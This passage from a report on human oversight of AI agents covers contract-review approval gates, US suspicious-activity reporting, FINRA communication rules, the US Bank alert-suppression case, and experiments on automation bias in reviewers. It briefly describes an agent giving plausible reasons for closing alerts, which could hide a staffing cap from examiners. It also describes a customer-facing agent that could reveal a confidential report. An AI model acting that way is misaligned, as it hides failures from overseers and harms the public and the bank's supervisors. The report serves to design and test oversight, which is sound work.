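More recent comparisons are mixed. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) cites an earlier test by the same researchers in which language models were at least as accurate as junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers, and cost less. BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown* (2026) reports an April 2026 test in which three judges scored reviews of 19 commercial contracts without knowing who had written them. A lawyer received 4.56 out of 10, the legal AI product Ivo 4.52 and Claude for Word 3.50. The lawyer took about half an hour per contract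 and Ivo less than three minutes. But Ivo's maker designed the test, the article closely follows the company's press release, and one lawyer can't represent the profession. It is also hard to call the lawyer's or Ivo's reviews good when both scored below 5 out of 10.

*LegalHalluLens* (2026) tested whether an AI system correctly described the clauses it found in US commercial contracts, and its results were much less favourable. Even the best configuration's descriptions of detected clause contents contradicted the contract 58.6% of the time. The paper recommends that people review all flagged clauses about obligations and numbers. The Vals AI scores come from different tasks and scoring rules, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly, but together they suggest that finding a clause is much easier than reporting what it commits the company to.

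Most such tests give partial credit, which can mislead a company that signs whole contracts. If an agent handles each clause correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 40 clauses of a contract right only 45% of the time. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) separates partial-credit tests from those in which a system must meet every requirement. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark and LegalReasonBench are of the stricter kind, though both cover more than contract review. On Harvey's benchmark, the best system fully completed about 7% of legal matters in May 2026 and 25% in October. On LegalReasonBench, no model completed any. The improvement on Harvey's benchmark suggests that the 2025 results probably understate current products, but the best system in October still got something wrong or left something out in three quarters of matters.

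AI drafting can also look professional and still contain mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) describes how a clause that limits liability can omit exceptions that the law or the negotiation requires, and how a jurisdiction clause can assume the wrong court. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reported a test in which every AI tool gave incomplete or inaccurate company details when it had to read them from a screenshot, and only the human lawyer got them right. On another task, all the tools reproduced a 10% penalty correctly, but one lawyer wrote 9%.

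### A routine renewal

The drug maker pays $18,000 a year to have a laboratory freezer maintained. Sixty days before the contract expires, the company's agent retrieves it, gets a price of $18,500 for the next year and prepares the renewal.

The chief financial officer has authorised such renewals in advance if the total is under $25,000, the term is one year, the supplier is the same legal entity as before, the price rises by no more than 5% and the wording is identical to the company's template. The approval gate can check all five conditions with ordinary software. Even the wording check needs no language model, because it only tests for an exact match, so approval doesn't depend on the agent's reading of the contract.

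The renewal meets every condition and no rule blocks it, so the agent sends it. This contract does not need a review screen, but the finance team should include such renewals in a sampling audit, which checks a random share of completed cases.

Now suppose the supplier returns the document with a three-year term. The commitment rises to $55,500 and the wording no longer matches the template, so the gate blocks the renewal and sends it to the procurement director. The director needs to see the changed sentence and the new total, and can decide in a few minutes.

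### A four-year supply agreement

The same company wants to buy $2 million of glass vials a year for four years. Its standard terms cap the supplier's liability at $4 million, except for the cost of product recalls, which is uncapped. The supplier's draft caps liability at $500,000, including for recalls. If cracked vials led to a $6 million recall, the supplier would owe the full amount under the drug maker's terms. Under the supplier's draft, it would owe $500,000 and the drug maker would have to pay the other $5.5 million.

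The agent splits the draft into clauses and matches each one with the company's template. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a way to compare the clauses in both directions. The system first checks whether the contract clause implies everything in the template clause, which would reveal an omission such as the missing exception for recalls. It then checks whether the template clause implies everything in the contract clause, which would reveal an addition such as the new $500,000 limit.

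Two rules stop the agreement. The total of $8 million exceeds the chief financial officer's limit, so the board has to approve it. The general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, must also approve the change to the liability clause, whatever the contract is worth. A gate that checked only the annual price would have sent the agreement to the chief financial officer, not the board.

| What the approver must see | Freezer renewal, after the supplier's change | Vial supply agreement |
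| --- | --- | --- |
| Total commitment | $55,500 over three years | $8 million over four years, plus any exit fees |
| Counterparty | The supplier's legal name, compared with last year's | The exact company that will sign, and whether its parent guarantees its promises |
| Departures from standard terms | The sentence that changes the term | Both liability clauses in full, side by side, with page numbers |
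| Who or what proposed it | The supplier changed the term, and the agent prepared the renewal | The supplier wrote the clause, the agent prepared the agreement, and a named employee set the agent's limits |

Given how the AI tools handled company details in the drafting test, the software should take the supplier's name from the contract and check it against an official company register. It should also tie each approval to one exact version of the contract. Otherwise the supplier could change the liability clause after the general counsel approved it, and the agent could send the new version with the old approval.

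*From Data Room to Report* (2026) presents LEXI, an unfinished system for lawyers who examine a company before a takeover. LEXI shows each extracted term with the supporting passage and its page, so a lawyer can quickly check whether the system has misread the passage. Lawyers correct the results and remain responsible for the legal judgements.

Quoting the contract doesn't reveal a passage that the system never found. If a schedule on page 94 of the vial agreement also removes the supplier's duty to replace faulty goods, a perfect quotation of the liability clause on page 12 won't show it. The screen should also list any text that matches nothing in the template and link to the complete contract. With $8 million at stake, the general counsel's team should read the clauses on liability, indemnity and termination themselves before they see the agent's summary.

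The board members have to decide whether the company should depend on one supplier of vials for four years. They don't need to do the same reading, and most of them couldn't judge the liability clause. But they need to know that the general counsel accepted the lower limit, and why. A short written reason, such as insurance that already covers recalls, would also give an auditor something to check besides a signature.

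## Compliance review of alerts, reports and communications

A director who reviews contracts can stop a bad one before it binds the company. But in money-laundering compliance, the most harmful mistake is usually to do nothing. If a bank closes an alert about a drug trafficker's account, no customer complains and the police don't hear about the account. A reviewer who approves only the reports the bank sends to the government will never see the closed alert.

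### One alert from detection to decision

Suppose a used-car dealer makes eleven cash deposits of $9,000 to $9,800 in three weeks, then wires $100,000 to a foreign company he has never paid before. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so he may be keeping his deposits small to avoid those reports. The bank's monitoring software detects the pattern and raises an alert.

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, requires banks to have a compliance programme with internal controls, a designated compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. Banks choose the thresholds at which their software raises alerts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Bancorp* (2018), a settlement with US Bank's parent company, supervisors expect banks to base these thresholds on risk, test them and have the system independently validated. They also expect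 banks to employ enough people to handle the resulting alerts.

The next step is triage, deciding whether an alert needs investigation or has an obvious innocent explanation. The reporting rule doesn't require a person to do this, so an agent may close alerts alone as long as the bank's programme as a whole still detects suspicious activity.

If the alert is not closed at triage, an investigator collects the dealer's account history, his business records and whatever the bank knows about the foreign company. An agent can do much of this in minutes. It might find that the dealer sold eleven cheap cars for cash and that the foreign company exports spare parts.

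The bank then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects these reports. *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to file if the transactions total at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve illegal funds or are an attempt to evade the Act. The bank must also report transactions with no apparent lawful purpose if it has examined the available facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

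A bank has 30 calendar days to file a report after it first detects facts that may justify one, or 60 if it hasn't identified a suspect. An alert alone may not start this period, but an agent that has gathered the facts and concluded that they are suspicious might start it, even if no person has opened the case. A bank that requires human approval after the agent's work should count the wait for approval as part of the 30 days.

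SARs are confidential, and a bank must not reveal that one exists except where the rule allows it. If the same agent investigates the dealer and answers his emails, it could mention the report when he asks why his wire is late. The bank should not give any agent that talks to customers access to SAR files.

| Step | What US rules require | Supervisory expectation or custom | What an agent may do alone |
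| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | A programme with internal controls | Thresholds based on risk, with testing and independent validation | Watch transactions and raise alerts |
| Triage | No named human reviewer | Enough investigators for the alerts | Close alerts, within limits the bank has tested |
| Investigation | Confidentiality about any SAR | A case file with the evidence | Collect records and draft the case |
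| Decision to file | A report within 30 or 60 days | Sign-off by compliance staff | Decide and file, on the wording of the rule |
| Decision not to file | No record of the reasons | A written explanation, at many banks | Close the case, ideally with its reasons on file |
| After filing | Copies and supporting documents for five years | Follow-up on continuing activity | Monitor the account and draft a further report |

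### The claim that a person must approve each report

The US reporting rule for SARs places the duty on "every bank" and doesn't name anyone who must read or sign the report, though sellers of compliance software often claim that the law requires a human to approve each one. The SAR guidance that FinCEN and the banking regulators issued in October 2025 doesn't add a human approver either. It covers cash deposits that customers split to avoid reports, continuing activity and decisions not to file (FinCEN, 2025).

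The claim may come from treating good advice as law. The law firm Phelps Dunbar's *Agentic AI* (2025) recommends human sign-off on SARs as one of several safeguards for community banks, but cites no rule that requires it.

The law requires people to run the programme. Banks must designate at least one person to coordinate and monitor daily compliance. FinCEN (2026) also notes that, under a law enacted in 2021, the duty to establish, maintain and enforce the programme must be performed by persons in the United States who are accessible to regulators. A bank therefore couldn't appoint an AI agent as its compliance officer. But the officer could be responsible for the 1,000 reports an agent files in a year without reading each one, much as a factory manager is responsible for goods that nobody has inspected individually.

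FinCEN wrote in its penalty decision against US Bank, *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), that a bank with a named officer still fails the requirement if the officer lacks the authority, resources or time to do the job. An officer in charge of an agent should at least be able to stop it, change its limits and have people check its decisions.

Approving each report would also do little to catch crime that the agent misses. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 alerts, 50 of which should be reported. It sends 60 reports for approval, 20 of them unnecessary, and closes 10 suspicious cases by mistake. An approver who reads all 60 reports can remove the 20 unnecessary ones, which spares some innocent customers and saves investigators' time. The approver can't recover any of the 10 missed cases, because the agent never sent them.

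A bank that wants to find those 10 cases has to examine what the agent closed. The October 2025 guidance doesn't make this easier, because it confirms that a bank has "no requirement or expectation" to document a decision not to file, according to the credit union regulator NCUA (2025). Earlier guidance had suggested keeping such records, as reported in JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. The change makes sense for human investigators, who can use the time they save on more serious cases. An agent can record its reasons in almost no time, so a bank has little to gain from leaving them out.

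#### What the 2026 proposal would change

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a broad reform of compliance programmes. According to the *Fact Sheet* (2026), the compliance officer would have to be in the United States, and banks would have to direct more attention to higher-risk customers and less to lower-risk ones. When deciding whether to take enforcement action, FinCEN's director would also consider whether a bank uses tools, such as AI, that demonstrate that its programme is effective. A bank would struggle to demonstrate this with an agent whose closed alerts it had never checked.

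If a bank had designed its programme properly, FinCEN would generally act only against significant or systemic failures to carry it out. One wrongly closed alert would probably not qualify, but a fault that made the agent close every alert about car dealers might.

The proposal was not yet law in autumn 2026. The accounting firm BDO (2026) reported in August that FinCEN had not announced a target date for a final rule, and that banks would have about 12 months to comply after one was issued. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the banking agencies' matching rules as proposals in late October.

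### Broker communications that need a named approver

FINRA, the body that regulates US brokers, has long required a human to approve each retail communication before the firm uses it. Under Rule 2210, the approver must be a registered principal, a manager with the appropriate FINRA qualification. A retail communication is a written message that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 calendar days.

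If an agent writes a newsletter that recommends a bond fund to 5,000 customers, the firm needs an approval gate that holds the newsletter until a principal approves it, and a screen that shows the principal the full text. Another agent may check the draft for exaggerated claims first, but it can't replace the principal. US regulators evidently say so when they want an individual's approval, which makes it harder to read the same requirement into a SAR rule that mentions only the bank.

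Rule 2210 makes exceptions for some communications, including posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither make a recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services. Firms can supervise these the same way they supervise correspondence, which is FINRA's term for written messages to 25 or fewer retail investors.

Rule 3110 allows a risk-based review of correspondence, so nobody has to approve every message before it is sent. A firm might let an agent answer customers' questions, have software search the answers for promises of guaranteed returns, and ask a supervisor to read the suspect messages and a random sample of the rest. The firm must record who reviewed a message and when. Opening a message doesn't count as reviewing it, so a log of opened messages would not be enough.

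Agents make it harder to tell which rule applies. An agent could send 5,000 customers the same recommendation worded 5,000 different ways, and the firm could argue that each message was correspondence. Treating them that way would defeat the purpose of Rule 2210. A cautious firm would have a principal approve the recommendation and limits on how the agent may reword it. FINRA began a broad review of its rules in 2025, so firms should check the current text of both rules before they remove a screen.

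### Below-the-line testing

A bank that lets software or an agent close cases without human review can use below-the-line testing to estimate how many suspicious cases it is missing. Investigators randomly sample cases that fell just below the alert threshold and examine them as they would ordinary alerts.

Suppose a bank's monitoring software scores cases from 0 to 100, and the bank investigates those that score at least 70. In a typical month, 4,000 cases score between 60 and 69. Investigators examine 200 of these and conclude that 10 need a SAR. At that 5% rate, the bank is probably missing about 200 reports a month in this range. The sample is small, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is nearly 100 missed reports, so the bank should lower its threshold to 60.

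The bank then tests the 6,000 cases a month that score between 50 and 59. Investigators examine 300 and find nothing to report. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 60 missed reports a month. If the bank repeats the test for ten months and finds nothing in 3,000 cases, the upper bound falls to 0.1%, or six a month. The bank could then reasonably leave these cases without human review, as long as it keeps sampling them.

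A bank can test an agent in the same way by having investigators review a sample of the alerts the agent closed. The sample should include alerts closed with high confidence as well as low, since the agent may have been confident and still missed a serious case. The investigators shouldn't know which alerts the agent closed, or they may assume there is nothing to find.

The test can't find transactions that never reach the monitoring software, and it prevents nothing if the bank ignores the result. Both problems occurred at US Bank.

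### How US Bank fitted its alerts to its staff

U.S. Bancorp, the parent company of US Bank, settled in February 2018 with prosecutors, who deferred two criminal charges for two years. US Bank was then the fifth-largest bank in the United States. In the agreed statement of facts, the company admitted that the bank had tested below its alert thresholds, learned that it was missing many suspicious transactions and then stopped testing.

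The bank had used a monitoring system called SearchSpace since 2004. One tool in it scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer, and another applied a set of rules. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set the scoring tool to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, regardless of how many transactions looked risky. The bank cut this number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although it was growing. It also capped alerts from the six rules that produced the most. In June 2013, a report on wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

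The caps saved money on staff. For much of this period the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators, and it had 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. As early as 2005, the bank acknowledged in internal documents that staffing increasingly determined the caps, and called this a risk.

#### What the tests found

In a December 2009 memo, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer reported the results of below-the-line tests to the chief compliance officer. Investigators had examined 47 cases just outside the threshold, and 17 had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). The memo gave this as 26%, but 17 of 47 is 36%. The officer wrote that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that a regulator could easily argue for investigating more alerts. He asked for a meeting about hiring, got no reply and asked again in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two more investigators.

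The results had not improved by November 2011, when the employee who ran the tests reported average SAR rates of 30% to 80% for the four rules the bank tested. FinCEN puts the overall average for that year at 50%. At that rate, half the cases investigators opened below the threshold would have produced a report.

The bank stopped the tests in April 2012. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed anyway. This claim was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed the threshold. According to the settlement, the main reason was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank lacked the staff to investigate. The employee left this out of the minutes partly because he knew that the OCC, the bank's main supervisor, could ask to see them.

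A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the fixed limit on the scoring tool's alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced the limit with score thresholds, but set them to produce roughly the same 500 alerts a month. An examiner who looked only at the new settings would have seen ordinary thresholds. The caps on the rules stayed until 2014.

Human sign-off didn't help. The OCC had recommended an independent validation of SearchSpace, but as late as 2013 the employee who managed the system wrote the validation himself. He asked a colleague to acknowledge having reviewed it, and assured the colleague that he was "not making any representation" that he was "validating anything".

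#### What the bank had missed

An OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank found evidence of the limits in early 2014. The bank later reanalysed transactions from the six months before it fixed each problem. The new analysis produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 SARs, covering transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late reports, which covered more than $318 million of suspicious activity, to suppressed alerts.

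The reanalysis produced about one SAR for every 11 alerts, a much lower rate than in the tests. This is probably because it also included cases further below the old thresholds, where suspicious activity is rarer. A bank can't assume that the SAR rate just below a threshold holds for all cases below it.

Some of the missed activity never entered the monitoring system. US Bank let people without accounts send money through Western Union at its branches, although it knew that SearchSpace wouldn't monitor those transfers. In 2012 it handled 1.1 million Western Union transactions worth $582 million, about half of them for non-customers. Testing SearchSpace's thresholds could not have found suspicious transfers by these non-customers.

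The bank also failed to report a customer whom its staff had investigated. Scott Tucker ran an illegal payday-lending business through accounts in the names of companies that Native American tribes supposedly owned. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* reports that an investigator told supervisors in 2011 that Tucker "really does hide behind a bunch of shell companies". The bank closed the tribal accounts but filed no SAR. It left his other accounts open, opened new ones, and took in over $176 million more from the business. It reported him only after prosecutors served a subpoena in November 2013.

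#### The cost

Prosecutors set a penalty of $528 million, including $75 million for the OCC, and FinCEN required another $70 million. The announced figures overlap, since the Federal Reserve (2018) lists FinCEN's penalty as $185 million. *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives a total of $613 million across all agencies.

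By the time of the settlement, US Bank had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts. If an investigator costs $100,000 a year, employing 200 more for the five years to 2014 would have cost $100 million, or about a sixth of the penalties. The comparison is rough because the penalties also covered Tucker, the Western Union transfers and inaccurate reports of cash transactions.

FinCEN's 2026 proposal wouldn't excuse a bank that did this today, because it treats consistently failing to carry out internal controls because of a lack of resources as a material failure of the programme, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). FinCEN also continues to impose large penalties. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for failures in its programme and its reporting of suspicious activity, according to Legal 500's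 *AML Compliance Failures* (2026).

An AI agent could have reviewed all 57,000 flagged customers, which 30 investigators could not, but it would still have passed some of them to those investigators. If it had passed on 5,000, the bank would have been tempted to adjust it until it sent only as many as they could handle. This would have restored the cap and made it harder to see, because the agent would have given a plausible reason for each alert it closed.

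### Claims and opinions about AI triage

A vendor's figure for how many alerts its agent clears is of little use on its own. Even without AI, US Bank left more than 99.8% of the customers in its June 2013 wire report unreviewed. A useful figure would also include the share of suspicious cases that the agent closed by mistake, based on a random sample that people checked independently. That sample should come from the alerts of the bank that will use the agent, since an agent that works well on credit-card fraud may miss suspicious cash deposits by a car dealer.

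Few banks may be able to produce such evidence yet. Bhavi Mehta of the consulting firm Bain said in May 2026 that AI was still experimental at most financial firms, which had introduced it only in very narrow areas (*Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, The Business Times).

Surveys are more common than measurements. Moody's *Human in the loop* reports a survey of 600 risk and compliance professionals, of whom 53% were using or testing AI, up from 30% in 2023. About 84% agreed that AI had significant advantages, but only 30% saw them clearly in practice. About 42% considered human oversight mandatory, and about 5% were comfortable with fully autonomous systems.

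The survey collected opinions, and Moody's sells compliance software. The 42% isn't evidence that the law requires a person to approve a SAR, nor is the 5% evidence that autonomous triage is safe. The survey didn't measure how many suspicious cases people or AI systems miss. Moody's suggests that banks may eventually treat agents like new analysts, who get more autonomy after rigorous review. This resembles the "synthetic employees" idea that the Financial Stability Board dropped in October.

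The European Banking Authority (EBA), which sets rules for banks in the EU, has taken a position between full autonomy and human approval of every case. According to The Business Times, Alain Otaegui, an EBA policy expert, said the technology already existed to fully automate know-your-customer checks, in which a bank establishes who its customers are. Banks may automate these checks to a high degree, but he said they must keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". For credit assessments, his colleague Ruta Merkeviciute wanted people to check the results at several points along a chain of AI processes.

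These remarks come from an interview and are not binding. Otaegui didn't define the minimum, so a bank that opens 10,000 accounts a month might think one officer with a dashboard is enough. Merkeviciute worried about false positives, where AI wrongly flags honest customers. Those customers can complain, but a criminal who opened an account with a forged passport won't, so the officer would also need to check a sample of the accounts the agent approved.

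## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

An officer who checks a sample of new accounts will catch a forged passport only if they recognise it as forged. Banks rarely know how often their staff do, because nobody counts the forgeries that get through. In an experiment, researchers know which of an AI's answers are wrong, so they can count how many people correct.

### People with AI compared with either alone

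*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. The experiments compared people alone, an AI alone and people using the AI, and the person nearly always made the final decision. Differences are given as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (how widely the scores vary). People using the AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

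A company that already has an agent needs to know whether adding a reviewer gives better results than the agent alone. In these experiments, that depended on whether people or the AI performed better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same screen for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI. The AI was also right 73% of the time at identifying birds, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%. In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 answers, a catch rate of at least 63%. In the hotel task, they introduced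 more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

A review that lowers accuracy can still be worth its cost, because accuracy scores usually count every mistake equally. In the earlier contract example, the director's review lowers the share of right decisions from 98% to about 94%, because the director blocks some good contracts. The review still saves money, since approving a bad contract costs fifty times as much as blocking a good one.

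Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text and images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people did better with the AI than without it (g = 0.53), but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results included the AI working alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage.

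Teams did better in the 2026 analysis when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, because the experiments differed in many other ways. But it supports asking the director to judge whether the company should depend on one supplier for four years, instead of repeating the agent's comparison of clauses.

### Wrong advice shown to experts

The averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, and only the wrong ones test whether a reviewer can catch an error. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 test of this by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions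 were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested the effect of false alarms. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. Some of the markings pointed to an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there. The table shows the results of both experiments by the readers' experience.

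| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly after a right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly after a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear without AI | The same scans rated clear with a false AI finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

When the suggested rating was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. The most experienced readers of the brain scans were not misled at all, but each percentage for the scans is based on only 30 readings. The form of the advice may also matter, because a reader can examine a marked spot and see that it is an ordinary blood vessel, while a suggested rating doesn't point to anything they can check. If so, an agent that labels a contract "low risk" would be harder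 to correct than one that quotes the clause it relied on.

Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the difference on them was about 28 points.

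The doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The course didn't fully protect them from AI errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

Reviewers can also fail by ignoring good advice. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, those who could use a language model scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that may be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. That model is now several generations old, but the result shows that people can fail to benefit from a good AI.

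### Overseers who see discriminatory recommendations

The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight partly to protect people from discrimination. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether oversight does this. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay, so the professionals' pay depended on choosing well.

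About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both AIs equally, and not very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a computer's advice, rather than automation bias.

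The discriminatory advice still changed the professionals' choices. They slightly favoured women when working without AI, but favoured men when using the generic AI. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans. An overseer can therefore resist most of an AI's recommendations and still pass on its bias.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger influence. Its 528 participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview, with or without simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some did so even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

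The difference may come from the applicants. The European professionals compared people with different incomes, education and interview scores, so they had their own reasons to disagree with the AI. Wilson and colleagues deliberately used résumés of similar quality, so following the AI's recommendation was an easy way to decide.

It also means that almost none of the individual choices in the American experiment were mistakes. The discrimination was visible only in the overall pattern, so a loan officer who sees one refusal at a time would miss it. A lender needs to compare refusal rates across groups, which it can do without an approval screen.

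### Rare errors are easier to miss

The agents that companies want to trust make far fewer errors than the AI in these experiments. That should reduce total harm, but it also makes the reviewer's task harder. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for a weapon in a suitcase X-ray, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They call this the low-prevalence effect.

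*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in one artificial baggage-screening task quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when 10% or fewer of the images contain one.

Experts are affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the clinic, where only three or four women in every 1,000 screened are likely to have the disease. They may also have been more careful in the later session because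 they knew it was a test.

Researchers have proposed several reasons for the effect. People may stop searching sooner, need stronger evidence before they call something a target, or look less at places that resemble a target.

In reviews of an agent's work, the rare targets are the agent's errors, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of them as they become rarer. In the contract example, cutting the agent's error rate from 2% to 0.5% raises the catch rate the director needs from about 9% to about 36%, and may also make the director less likely to reach it. These experiments used images, though, and a contract clause may be easier or harder to overlook than a tumour.

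Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that better AI gives human overseers a greater incentive to delegate, and concludes that the best joint performance may require lower-quality AI. A company shouldn't buy a worse agent for this reason. If the agent gets 2% of contracts wrong and the director catches 60% of those, 0.8% of all contracts are bad and go through. If the agent gets 0.5% wrong and the director catches only 20% of those, 0.4% go through. The better agent still does less harm, but the review adds very little.

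### Which screen designs help

Designers have proposed many ways to keep reviewers attentive. The evidence for them is uneven, and some popular ideas have done little in tests.

**Deciding before seeing the AI's answer.** A director could record a view of a contract before the screen shows the agent's recommendation. This should prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer seen, and it would leave a record of how often the director and the agent disagree. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this but gives no figure for how many more errors it catches. The European experiment tested a weaker version, in which professionals stated which characteristics they valued before they saw any recommendations. The discriminatory AI still influenced them. Having them record a choice between the two applicants first might have worked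 better, but the experiment did not do this.

**Forced pauses.** *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that making people wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, and neither did using an eye tracker to show them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. A ten-second delay on the "Approve" button would therefore be a weak safeguard, since the reviewer can spend that time thinking about something else.

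**Explanations.** The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from explaining the AI's answers. The 2026 analysis found that AI helped people more when it came with explanations, but it compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so it doesn't show that explanations helped people catch more of the AI's errors. If an explanation persuades people to follow an AI that is usually right, their average score will rise even if they also accept more of its mistakes.

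**Confidence scores** also had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis, but a more recent trial is more encouraging. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also a preprint, tested 72 doctors who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which came with deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

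The trial can't show which of these features helped. It may also overstate the benefit, because the researchers planted the errors in the advice, and models may easily detect mistakes they didn't make. If ChatGPT made a real mistake and all three models made the same one, the light could turn green and make a doctor more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

**Planted errors.** A possible remedy for the low-prevalence effect is to make errors less rare by adding some on purpose. Airports already do this with software that adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags. Becker and colleagues tested the idea with 102 students, who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary images contained a T. The researchers then added 50 more images with feedback. Half of the added images contained a T for one group of students, and all of them did for the other group. Both groups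 found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, and false alarms stayed rare.

The students improved mainly on the kind of target the researchers planted. In a second experiment, the students looked for both T and O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted images. Further tests suggested that the planted images helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the improvement.

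For contracts, this means that planting bad liability caps may teach a director to find bad liability caps but do little to help them notice a missing duty to replace faulty goods. A company should vary the planted errors and base them on mistakes its agent has made. It also needs an approval gate that stops a contract with a planted error from going to the supplier if the director approves it.

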